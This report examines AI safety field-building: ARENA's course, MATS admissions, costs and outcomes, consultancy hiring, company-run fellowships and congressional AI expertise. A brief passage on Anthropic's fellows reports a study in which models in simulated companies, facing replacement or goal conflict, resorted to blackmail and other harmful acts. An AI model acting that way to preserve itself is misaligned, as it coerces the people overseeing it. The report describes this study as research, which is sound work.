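A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. In the second week participants write a small one from scratch, then look for its "circuits", the groups of components that together perform a particular task. In the third week they build two kinds of learning program. A deep Q-network learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and picks the best. Proximal policy optimisation adjusts the program's behaviour directly, but in small steps so that one bad update does not ruin it. Participants then use proximal policy optimisation to train a language model, with a reward based on which answers people prefer. In the fourth week they write tests for dangerous abilities,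 using software from the UK AI Security Institute.

Everyone who finished answered the final survey, so missing replies cannot explain the gains. But the scores measure confidence, and people may judge themselves differently after five weeks among experts. At the start, the later group rated itself lower than the earlier one in three of the four subjects and the same in interpretability, even though it came from a larger pool of applicants and included more doctoral students. ARENA asked the earlier group whether its first ratings had been accurate, and roughly equal numbers said they had been too high, too low and about right. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and a similar test at the end would be better evidence of what participants had learned.

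The estimates of learning time add up to 9.6 weeks for material that ARENA teaches in four. One participant thought the speed mattered less than having "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Anyone can download the exercises for free, but few people finish them alone.

### Jobs, costs and the skills that matter

When the May–June course ended, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months, all offered before the course began. Another six were applying for particular jobs, two of which they had found through being at ARENA. ARENA had earlier reported eight confirmed job offers after its fifth course, most of which also predated the course. These jobs show that ARENA attracts employable people, and attending may well help them do their work better.

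ARENA's end-of-course reports cover too short a period to show how many participants stay in the field. ARENA (2025) lists employers and fellowships that alumni have joined, including Apollo Research and the UK institute, but gives no numbers. It is therefore impossible to work out a reliable cost per additional researcher.

ARENA's cost per participant is easier to estimate. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895, and ARENA had 33 participants in its fourth course. If the grant paid for that course alone, each place cost about £7,450. Open Philanthropy gave another £817,200 in 2025. If this covered three courses of about 28 people each, the cost was about £9,700 per participant, more than 20 times what BlueDot spent per student in 2022. ML4Good's residential camps, which are shorter and less technical, cost around €1,500 per participant.

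A former participant argues in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that the course works mainly as a signal to employers. In this view, ARENA picks people who would have reached the best fellowships anyway, and the field lacks research skills more than the knowledge in ARENA's exercises. The proposal would require applicants to finish the exercises before entry and give participants four one-week research projects instead. One of ARENA's organisers agreed that such projects might be more useful to people who had already done the exercises, but expected few to finish them by themselves. He added that many programmes already offer research practice, while few teach these technical skills. His point about self-study is better supported than his point about other programmes, given how much participants say they rely on the setting.

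### Testing what people would have done anyway

The organiser also said that ARENA had compared applicants just above and just below its admission standard, but had not published the results. Attending seemed to make a difference, though he could not tell whether that came from what people learned or from having ARENA on their CVs.

Thomas-Walters wants programmes to do this kind of study openly. Her method, regression discontinuity, relies on the fact that applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff are usually much alike. Let S be an applicant's score, c the cutoff, and Y equal to 1 if the person works full time on AI safety 18 months later and 0 otherwise. The effect of admission is the jump at the cutoff:

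effect = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]

The first term is the share of narrowly admitted applicants who work in the field, and the second is the same share among those narrowly rejected. If the shares were 40% and 30%, the programme would have raised a borderline applicant's chance of working in the field by 10 percentage points, even though it could truthfully advertise 40%.

A single course is too small for this. With 30 people on each side and shares of around 35%, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20 points in either direction. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes pooling applicants from several programmes. Researchers could find most outcomes on LinkedIn, but programmes would need a legal basis, such as new consent, to use old application scores.

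A recruiter for ML4Good objected that the method measures the wrong people, because programmes expect most of their benefit to come from a few exceptional participants, who are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, and the study would settle only whether to admit a few more or a few fewer people. It would still be clearly better than asking graduates what they think they would have done otherwise. ML4Good published its own assessment, including a response rate and full costs, the day before commenting on hers, and said it aimed to add a comparison group for its next course.

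Even a perfect version would not show whether employers could have filled the same jobs with equally good candidates. If they could have, the course has changed who works in the field without making it larger. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers whom they would have chosen instead. Courses may also save employers time by screening applicants, but that benefit is separate from adding researchers.

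### More ways in

ARENA suits people who can spend five weeks in London. For those who cannot, TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time technical course. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* uses ARENA's materials on 14 Saturdays, with an in-person instructor. It is free apart from a refundable $300 deposit.

Universities now offer some of the same teaching for credit. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026) includes lectures on cyber capabilities, reward hacking, regulation and the economic effects of AI, and students must submit an assignment to be considered for a place. By contrast, in October 2026 the Center for AI Safety announced a free introductory course on Coursera, an online teaching platform, in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

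### Engineers for hire

Training newcomers is slow, and the field might instead hire people who already have the skills. In *How much technical talent is there?* (March 2026), Schons, Bermejo and colleagues asked whether IT consultancies could supply such people. Coefficient paid for the study.

Schons and colleagues screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning services and together employed about 3.27 million people. Two reviewers classified 585 LinkedIn profiles by hand to learn what a suitable person's CV looks like. The researchers then tested keyword searches and language models against those judgements and combined the best of them in a statistical model.

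The model's middle estimate was 1,121 people with strong machine-learning research skills, or about one employee in 3,000, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The researchers detected nobody suitable in 126 of the firms, while 81 firms accounted for nearly 80% of the total.

"About a thousand" is only a rough guide, because such rare people are difficult to find from CVs. The combined method recognised 79% of suitable people in the test profiles but wrongly accepted 7.4% of unsuitable ones. Applied directly to all 3.27 million employees, that error rate would produce about 240,000 false matches. The model corrects for this with assumptions about how rare such people are, and the final number depends heavily on them. When Schons and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic, using keywords alone and the assumptions meant for consultancies, they got 9 researchers among 2,000 staff.

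Their test of actual work is more informative. They approached 97 companies, more than half of which were not on the list of 403. Twenty applied, and eight did a three-day trial in July and August 2025. The task was about "unlearning", which removes chosen knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Each company had to extend an existing method to remove the material in stages, connect it to a set of tests, and write up the results.

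Of the eight companies, three scored above 90% and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional recommendation, and three failed. Prices ranged from nothing to $350 an hour. The companies had chosen to apply, so typical consultancies would probably pass less often. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 30% and 40% on the same task, but those models are more than a year old. Newer models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which weakens the case for hiring consultants for this kind of work.

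Even the best consultancies wanted a senior alignment researcher to decide what they should build and why. Engineers for hire could ease the engineering shortage that Benjamin Todd describes, but they would increase the demand for experienced supervisors, who are also scarce.

### How a community passes on its beliefs

Courses and hiring programmes bring in skills, but newcomers also pick up a view of what matters. In a 2024 study, Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruism, research on existential risk and AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers. Each voluntary step brings the student closer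 to the same set of ideas.

They examine four practices that keep the community together:

- Career advice and online forums direct people towards certain jobs and teach them which arguments carry weight.
- Forecasting turns beliefs about future AI into dates and probabilities that others can repeat.
- Safety research puts the community's concerns into technical form and circulates through its own websites.
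- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the community has chosen.

Members take these ideas with them when they move into companies, universities and government. Ahmed and colleagues think this gives a small community considerable influence over how the public and politicians view AI. Large sums from the FTX Future Fund in 2022 added to that influence, which continued after the fund collapsed.

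ARENA's practice supports part of their account. It advertises mainly through the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety channels and its own mailing list, and it selects people partly for how likely they are to work on safety. During the May–June course, participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of ten, and 18 of the 26 at least partly changed their career goals. ARENA says it would be just as useful for someone to discover that the field was a poor fit, but the way it recruits makes that discovery less likely.

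The study is weaker as a criticism of the beliefs themselves. Medicine and economics also recruit through advisers, set readings and prizes, and a claim can be true even if people learned it from friends. The practical danger is that everyone makes the same mistake. Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem describes this exactly for numerical forecasts:

(group's error)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the forecasts

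A field that finds newcomers in a few places and gives them the same readings risks losing useful disagreement. Suppose the true answer to a question is 10. Two people who guess 6 and 8 have squared errors of 16 and 4, which average 10. Their joint forecast, the average of their guesses, is 7, with a squared error of 9. Two others who guess 6 and 12 are individually just as accurate, but their joint forecast is 9, with a squared error of only 1, because their mistakes partly cancel out. Recruiting people merely because they disagree would not be enough, since disagreement helps a group only if it does not come with much worse individual judgement.

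One reply is to make researchers' claims easier for outsiders to check, whatever the researchers believe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a written code with eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and companies could score research against it. The code has four levels of disclosure instead of requiring full publication, because some findings are dangerous or commercially secret. It is not meant to certify that an AI system is safe.

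To see whether such a code was needed, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. The upper end of his 95% Wilson interval for that result is 27.8%, so such citations are probably uncommon. The test is rather harsh, however, because a new paper can rarely cite someone else's replication of the result it is announcing. Navaie also classified all the papers himself and did not compare them with ordinary machine-learning research.

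Written norms would help most with the forums and research papers that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Newcomers could use them to learn when to distrust a popular result, and outsiders could use them to challenge one without first joining the community. Written norms would help much less with career advice or prizes, which affect what questions people ask. More university courses might help with those, because professors choose their own readings and admit students who have never visited the forums.

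### When recruiters recruit recruiters

The usual argument for field-building is that someone who brings two equally able people into AI safety contributes more than one researcher could. This holds only if enough of the people recruited eventually do research instead of recruiting others. BlueDot's planned staff of 50 would be about a twelfth of the number of technical safety researchers McAleese counted in 2025, and those employees could presumably do other useful work.

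Recruitment also uses researchers' time directly. ARENA's May–June course had guest speakers from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and its graduates then look for mentors and managers. Fellowships are already training some 2,000 researchers in 2026, with few experienced people to supervise them, so an extra beginner may reduce a senior researcher's output by more than the beginner adds.

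A recruiter who has never done research may not notice these drawbacks. Someone who has spent a year on an idea that failed, or struggled to get an unusual one taken seriously, can better advise a newcomer with no obvious next step. Recruiters without that experience tend to rely on established researchers to choose the topics, which makes the field more uniform. Some critics therefore think field-builders should first spend at least six months doing their own research.

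That would be excessive for someone who organises discussion groups, where teaching skill matters more, but it is more reasonable for people who design a technical curriculum or decide which research newcomers should join. ARENA already has practising researchers write and teach much of its material. Recruitment is also more valuable when it finds the supervisors, managers and founders the field lacks, which most introductory courses were not designed to do.

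## MATS: training researchers under mentors

MATS, the largest research fellowship in AI safety, places newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months of full-time work. A course can teach someone to run an experiment, but learning to choose a good one takes practice and criticism. The name first stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.

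The programme supported more than 500 researchers between late 2021 and January 2026, according to MATS (2026). In summer 2024 MATS had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors. Two years later, MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, who came from AI companies, non-profits and the UK AI Security Institute. MATS now runs three cohorts a year.

For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, and paid for housing, meals and travel. Larkin lists the same weekly stipend, $1,250, for the cohort that begins in January 2027, but twice as much for computing.

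### How MATS chooses its fellows

Every fellow joins a "stream", in which one or more mentors lead projects on a shared research agenda. Streams used to review their own applicants, but MATS centralised part of this work for its ninth cohort and much more of it for its tenth, in summer 2026. Growth in applications may explain the change. MATS received 878 completed applications for its seventh cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, one of its analyses of admissions.

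MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains the new procedure. Applicants fill in a form, which takes an hour or two, and choose broad areas such as experiments on models, theory or governance. A language model removes those who clearly fall below a minimum standard. Language models then grade the remaining applications against written criteria. In the experimental area, the grades combine into one score:

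score = 0.50 · r · research + 0.35 · technical + 0.15 · soft skills

technical = 0.50 · machine learning + 0.30 · software + 0.20 · mathematics

The factor r is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams, 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring subject and 0.60 if it is in a distant one. MATS says it welcomes people from other fields, but the penalty for distant experience is large. For example, a physicist might be graded out of ten at 8 for research, 6 for machine learning, 8 for software, 9 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills, which gives a technical grade of 7.2. If MATS treats physics as distant, the final score is 5.97, compared with 7.57 for the same grades with directly relevant experience.

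People with high enough scores apply to particular streams, whose mentors may interview them or set a test. Each stream then ranks the applicants it wants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for summer 2026, after removing seven duplicate applications:

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
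| Could apply to streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew interest from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on a stream's final ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, had put the acceptance rate at about 15% in an earlier forum comment.

The score agrees fairly well with the mentors' choices. In the experimental area, a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this is partly because mentors never saw most of the low scorers. Among the applicants they did see, the figure is 68%.

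When mentors choose fellows, they are only predicting who will do good research. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* compares applications with the ratings mentors later gave fellows. In three earlier cohorts, everything MATS knew at the application stage explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. Scores on a commercial coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings.

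Coding skill may still matter, because nearly everyone admitted had done well on the test, and a small spread of scores makes any correlation hard to see. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten for four cohorts, including the partly centralised one. Central review has let MATS handle more applications, but there is no evidence yet that it finds better researchers.

### Twelve weeks with a mentor

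Some mentors assign fellows a project topic, while others offer a short list or help fellows develop their own ideas. In summer 2026 the largest group of mentors, the "megastream", began with a session at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try some out and submit their preferences. In the second week, each fellow joined a project under the person who had pitched it.

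Fellows normally work 40 hours a week and meet their mentor for at least one hour a week. They can ask questions online between meetings. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes several streams with one meeting a week, although fellows at the Alignment Research Center often get two or three hours. One biosecurity mentor says he "will not debug code" but offers strategic advice twice a week.

MATS research managers provide much of the other help. They meet most fellows and mentors weekly, track progress and look for ways around obstacles. They may also comment on research plans, help with conference submissions or give career advice. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 programme told MATS afterwards that this support had saved them a median of four productive hours and was worth a median of $3,000. The benefit to each mentor is modest, but the support makes it easier for busy people to become mentors.

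Each fellow submits a research plan during the programme and presents a poster at a symposium at the end. Fellows can then apply to continue for 6 to 12 months. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and poster. In recent cohorts it has accepted about 80% of extension applicants, and about 75% of all fellows have continued. For the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS advertised an extension stipend of $7,680 a month.

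The extension now accounts for about 60% of the total time people spend at MATS. The "twelve-week fellowship" is therefore more like a trial period for a research post of up to a year, and most fellows pass it.

### What became of the fellows

MATS advertises that about 80% of its alumni work directly on AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team. According to a MATS conference announcement, these figures cover people who finished before 2025, so they exclude most of the newer fellows, including the entire largest cohort.

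Surveys give more detail but cover fewer people. In 2024, 72 alumni answered, a response rate of 46%. Even if all 72 worked on AI safety, the survey alone could not show that 80% of alumni did, because more than half did not answer.

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 people replied to another survey. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. It gives no response rate, but the rate would be about 28% if it surveyed all of the roughly 446 fellows it had supported by the end of that year.

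The employment results from 2025 are hard to use. MATS's table shows 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, but the accompanying text says 50% to 80% or more. In one group, 94% supposedly worked at safety organisations and 100% at frontier AI companies, which is possible only if nearly everyone was counted in both categories. The table doesn't show how many people joined the companies' safety teams and how many went elsewhere.

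The survey is more useful on how MATS helped. The most common answer was improved technical or research skill, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Together, the last three suggest that MATS is at least as valuable for helping people get noticed as for teaching them.

A manual analysis of 647 profiles covers current and former fellows of nine late-stage programmes, including 218 from MATS. Of the 647, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one afterwards, so 13 had done both. MATS tends to come late in the sequence, since 33 of its fellows had come from another fellowship and only 15 went on to one. At ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, by contrast, 8 fellows had done another fellowship before and 17 did one after.

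Some repetition of fellowships is reasonable, since three months is a short time to change careers. But a second fellowship takes up another mentor's time and another scarce place. The figure of 11% for people who continued to another programme is probably an underestimate, because the data include people who had not yet finished their first.

The analyst also estimated that 4.5% of the group, about 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. The analyst made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and no formal definition of safety work. It suggests that few fellows move directly into making AI more capable, although it excludes anyone the companies themselves place on a safety team.

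### What an additional researcher costs

No published figure gives MATS's full cost per fellow, but its payments allow a rough illustration. The summer stipend and computing budget come to $27,000. A six-month extension at $7,680 a month, with another $8,000 a month for computing, costs $94,080. If 75% of fellows continue for six months, the average is

$27,000 + 0.75 × $94,080 = $97,560.

The sum leaves out housing, meals, travel, offices and staff, and some extensions last twice as long, so the true cost is higher. If 80 of every 100 fellows end up working in AI safety, the cost of each *additional* researcher depends on how many of the 100 would have done so without MATS.

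| Illustrative assumption | In AI safety with MATS | In AI safety without MATS | Additional researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most had another way in | 80 | 60 | 20 | about $490,000 |
| Most needed MATS | 80 | 30 | 50 | about $195,000 |

Kidd's description of the alternatives makes the higher cost plausible. He wrote that many applicants MATS rejects are proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. Without programmes like MATS, he expected junior researchers to apply for grants and move to a research hub, hoping to find a mentor. Many of them would then still work in the field, but less effectively.

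One reason to favour the lower figure is that only 15% of the MATS fellows in the nine-programme analysis had done another fellowship first, so many may have had no established route into the field. A few exceptional cases could also matter more than the average. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research after taking part in MATS, says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

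Either figure is far above BlueDot's estimate of £7,500 for each person its introductory course added. The comparison is a little unfair to MATS, because much of the $97,560 pays for research as well as training. By January 2026, fellows had contributed to more than 160 papers with over 7,800 citations. A funder who would have paid for that research anyway can count part of the cost as researchers' wages.

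### Fellows and near misses

Choosing between the two assumptions requires knowing what happened to similar people who didn't get in. Laura Thomas-Walters has proposed comparing applicants just above and below an admission line. This suits MATS well because its central review now records the same information about every applicant, although the choice of line is important.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the score needed to apply to streams would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship, because both groups had much the same chance of joining MATS, close to zero. In the experimental area, no stream ranked any of the 14 lowest scorers who passed this cutoff in the usual way.

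The cutoff between an offer and the waiting list is a better place to compare applicants. Mentors considered all 189 people good enough to rank, and the lowest-ranked people who received offers should resemble the highest-ranked people on the waiting list.

Researchers would have to correct for people who changed sides. Some on the waiting list may get in after all, and others may succeed the next time. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 people, about 26% of those who applied for summer 2026, had applied before. The usual correction divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in participation:

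effect of MATS = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (M₁ − M₀)

Here Y₁ is the share of applicants narrowly offered a place who work in AI safety, and Y₀ is the same share among those narrowly refused. M₁ and M₀ are the shares of these two groups who ever took part in MATS. If Y₁ and Y₀ were 80% and 66%, and M₁ and M₀ were 90% and 20%, the effect would be 0.14 / 0.70, or 20 percentage points, which would match the higher-cost assumption in the table.

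One cohort is too small to establish this. Even with all 126 offers and all 63 people on the waiting list, the 14-point difference in outcomes would have a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction. Pooling four such cohorts would halve that margin, and MATS now runs four in little more than a year. A lottery among applicants whom mentors cannot rank against each other would give an even cleaner comparison.

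The study's comparison group would also include people who joined other fellowships. Someone who narrowly misses MATS and joins ERA instead may do just as well, which would make MATS look ineffective even if fellowships as a whole had a large effect. A funder deciding whether to enlarge MATS needs this comparison, but one deciding whether to fund fellowships at all needs to compare fellows with people who did no fellowship.

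### Supervisors are scarcer than students

More fellowships will help only if their graduates can find work. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. The problem they mentioned most often was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. Many able juniors were entering the field, but an organisation with money to hire them might have nobody to direct their work.

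A hiring mistake would badly hurt such an organisation, so it looks for people who need little supervision. It also trusts direct experience of working with someone more than publications, interviews or academic references. One interviewee complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A recommendation from a known safety researcher carries much more weight, which explains why fellowships have become a main route into jobs and why newcomers find it hard to get hired without one.

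These were impressions from a small sample, and MATS has an interest in concluding that fellowships matter. But its own numbers also suggest a limit on supervision. MATS had 2.25 fellows per mentor in summer 2024 and only 1.2 in summer 2026. It grew mainly by finding more mentors rather than asking each one to take more fellows.

The fellowship requires little of the mentors' time. Mentoring 120 fellows for an hour a week each over 12 weeks takes 1,440 hours, less than one person's working year. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has worked with about 60 fellows. Supervision is harder to provide after the fellowship, when an employer must direct a junior researcher every week for years.

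A small calculation shows how this limits growth. Suppose each supervisor can direct k juniors, a share p of juniors becomes ready to supervise each year, and a share d of supervisors leaves. The number of supervisors then grows each year by

g = kp − d.

With invented but plausible values of k = 3, p = 10% and d = 5%, growth is 25% a year. A field with 200 supervisors and 600 juniors would have 250 supervisors a year later, and room for 750 juniors. Sixty juniors would have become supervisors, leaving 540. There would then be 210 vacancies, plus any left by juniors who quit, and doubling the number of fellowship graduates would not increase that number.

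Faster promotion would create more vacancies. If 15% of juniors became supervisors each year instead of 10%, there would be 330. Training fewer people for longer may therefore enlarge the field more than training another class of beginners, provided the extra training produces supervisors.

Interviewees disagreed about how long the program should be. Some found three months too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates. They also wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence.

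MATS has since started a residency for people who want to pursue their own agenda for 6 to 24 months. Larkin lists salaries of $155,000 to $285,000 and an intake of up to 30 people a year. The residency is expensive, but it targets the shortage much more directly than another short fellowship would.

### Automation and the first job

The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Kidd, says in its introduction that coding agents have begun to reduce the engineering experience needed to run experiments. These tools might help beginners most. MATS sponsors the podcast, and the host donates to MATS.

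The hiring managers were less encouraging. Some teams at frontier companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and they were moving towards agents that build entire features. Experienced engineers got much more from these tools because they could see when the code was badly designed and tell the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted the agent's code and built on it until someone had to rewrite it.

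Both accounts can be right. A beginner can now do more, but so can everyone else, and an employer with a capable AI agent has less reason to pay a person for routine experiments. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. They expected judgement about which research is worth doing, and the ability to check and direct the work of AI systems, to become more valuable.

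MATS distinguishes "Iterators", who test and develop existing ideas, "Connectors", who create new research agendas, and "Amplifiers", who manage projects and help teams to grow. In late 2025 employers still mostly wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had predicted the job market, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked. Employers' forecasts are therefore a reason to teach more than coding, but a weak basis for redesigning a whole programme.

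People have usually learned research judgement by doing the routine work that AI is taking over. If employers stop hiring juniors, there will be few to promote, so the share who become supervisors will matter less. Fellowships could then become more important, since they can pay people to learn when no employer would. They would also need to change, with fellows spending less time carrying out a mentor's plan and more time choosing questions and finding mistakes in an AI agent's results.

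### Which research the fellowships back

Mentors choose most of the projects, so the supply of mentors largely determines what the next researchers will know. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Pranjal Garg treats each project as a bet on a line of research. Garg collected the public lists of projects and mentors from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each entry by theme to see which themes the field was betting on.

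Project lists show researchers' intentions months before a count of published papers can, but they are a less reliable guide to effort. A mentor may list five projects and supervise only one, and a stream with ten fellows may take up no more space on a list than one with a single fellow.

According to MATS's admissions data, 107 of the 126 people offered places in summer 2026 had applied for experimental research and 36 for theory, but only 20 for technical governance and 17 for policy and strategy. Applicants could choose several areas. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS decided to make interpretability less dominant within its technical research. Interpretability is also the largest topic in published safety papers, so a fellowship that let the available mentors determine its mix of topics would reinforce an existing imbalance.

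Kidd compares MATS to an index fund, which holds a little of everything because nobody knows what will do best. This approach is sensible when experts disagree as much as they do about AI. But an index fund buys more of whatever is already large, and a training programme built the same way will produce few people for neglected subjects unless it deliberately recruits mentors in those subjects. MATS has done this with its new biosecurity track.

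*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that the imbalance is broader, because almost all entry programmes are for researchers even though most people in the field agree that research is not its most neglected career. MATS's new track for founders and field-builders addresses part of this complaint. The interviewees had asked for something similar in governance, saying that candidates learn more inside a government office or think tank than from doing a policy project alone.

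### Fellowships run by AI companies

Frontier AI companies now train researchers themselves. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. They spend four months on research that matches the company's priorities, usually on a project that an Anthropic mentor proposed. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists a stipend of $3,850 a week, three times what MATS pays, and about $15,000 a month for computing. Larkin cites an estimate that 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants get in.

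Over 65% of the fellows have published work from the programme, some of it well known. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models in simulated companies and gave them access to email. When faced with replacement or a conflict over goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail. Another fellow developed a way to block whole classes of attacks on a model's safeguards using only a few examples, and Anthropic used it in its own protections.

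The programme is also a hiring route. More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic to work full time on AI safety. In its job advertisement, Anthropic looks for people interested in such a post but does not promise them an offer. It says it has helped many others find safety work elsewhere, but gives no number.

OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship in April. The pilot runs from September 2026 to February 2027, so it has no results yet. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and a mentor, and must produce substantial work, such as a paper or dataset. They get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams.

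A temporary programme for outsiders cannot replace a permanent team with access to unreleased models, although the timing doesn't show that the fellowship is a publicity exercise. Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with public tools and openly available models. The companies' programmes offer good mentors and generous budgets, but most of the special access that might justify training inside a company comes only with a job.

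### Does training for these companies make AI safer?

Some safety work can happen only inside a frontier company. The people Teichman interviewed distinguished research on new safety methods from the job of putting them into a product, which has to happen before a method can protect anyone. For example, a change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests must not make it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Outsiders can't study this work properly, and it requires engineers who know the company's systems.

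The same example worries critics, because an engineer who makes a model both safe and useful has also made a better product, which brings in money for the next, more capable model. The standard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano helped to invent. It trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and was meant as a step towards aligning AI with human wishes, but it also turned language models into assistants that companies could sell.

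Research on threats, too, can help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic's fellows built agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts. The result showed defenders that profitable automated attacks were possible, but it gave attackers the same information.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that most of the field's resources now support a plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research, and to do it faster than other systems can make AI more powerful. If the plan is right, safety researchers need to be where the best systems are. Opponents argue that any AI able to do this research would already be dangerous. Kidd thinks coding agents have shown that AI can do software work without being dangerous, though he grants sceptics would say alignment takes a kind of research judgement those agents lacked. Asked how well AI safety was going overall, he said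 he was "pretty confused".

The estimate that 4.5% of fellows work outside the companies' safety teams cannot resolve this disagreement, which is mostly about what the safety teams achieve. Job titles are a poor guide to that, and so is the number of people hired, because a company would often have filled the post with somebody else. In those cases, a fellow makes a difference only by doing the work better or by objecting to a decision that the other person would have accepted.

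Employees can object from inside a company only while it employs them. 80,000 Hours reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three people who were working to ensure that its models' behaviour could still be monitored. Later that month, the 80,000 Hours presenter Rob Wiblin urged staff at AI companies to ask whether their current project was their best chance to delay AI that improves itself, or to stop it going wrong. If not, he said, they should move at once. His test is more useful than a general rule for or against company jobs, but people who owe their training, income and shares to one employer will find it hard to apply honestly.

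MATS fellows depend less on a single employer than fellows in the companies' programmes do. They meet mentors from rival companies, non-profits and government, and can go on to work for any of them, including organisations that check what the companies do. In a company fellowship, the same company controls the choice of topic, provides the mentor and is the most likely to offer the fellow a job. Anthropic could answer some of the criticism by publishing where the two-thirds of its fellows it did not hire went, and how many of those it hired were still working on safety two years later.

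## Horizon and other fellowships that place experts in government

MATS and the companies' fellowships mainly train researchers. Lawmakers and officials also need people who understand AI, but they employ very few. Outside government, research centres such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) study policy questions and write for officials. Fellowships such as TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship pay experts to work inside congressional offices and federal agencies, usually for a year. Private donors fund Horizon fellows' salaries, and since 2023 critics have accused those donors of using the fellows to steer policy.

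### Why Congress has so few AI experts

Congress used to get technical advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office wrote about 750 reports in 23 years at the request of committee heads. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, oversaw it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how Congress abolished the office in the 1990s, when Newt Gingrich was pushing for smaller government. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, set up a science and technology team to take on the old office's mission. That team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but no full replacement.

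The person who handles AI in a legislator's own office usually handles several other subjects too. In October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*. Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first such staffer. Samuel Hammond, head of AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff often come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

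Companies readily explain AI to Congress. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. The companies also employ many of the people who understand AI best, at salaries Congress cannot match. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts but earns its money by selling chips, so its advice on export rules is not neutral.

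Other countries have done more than the United States to keep expertise in government. Germany never closed its equivalent of the US Office of Technology Assessment, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT was released. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits.

### Research centres that write for officials

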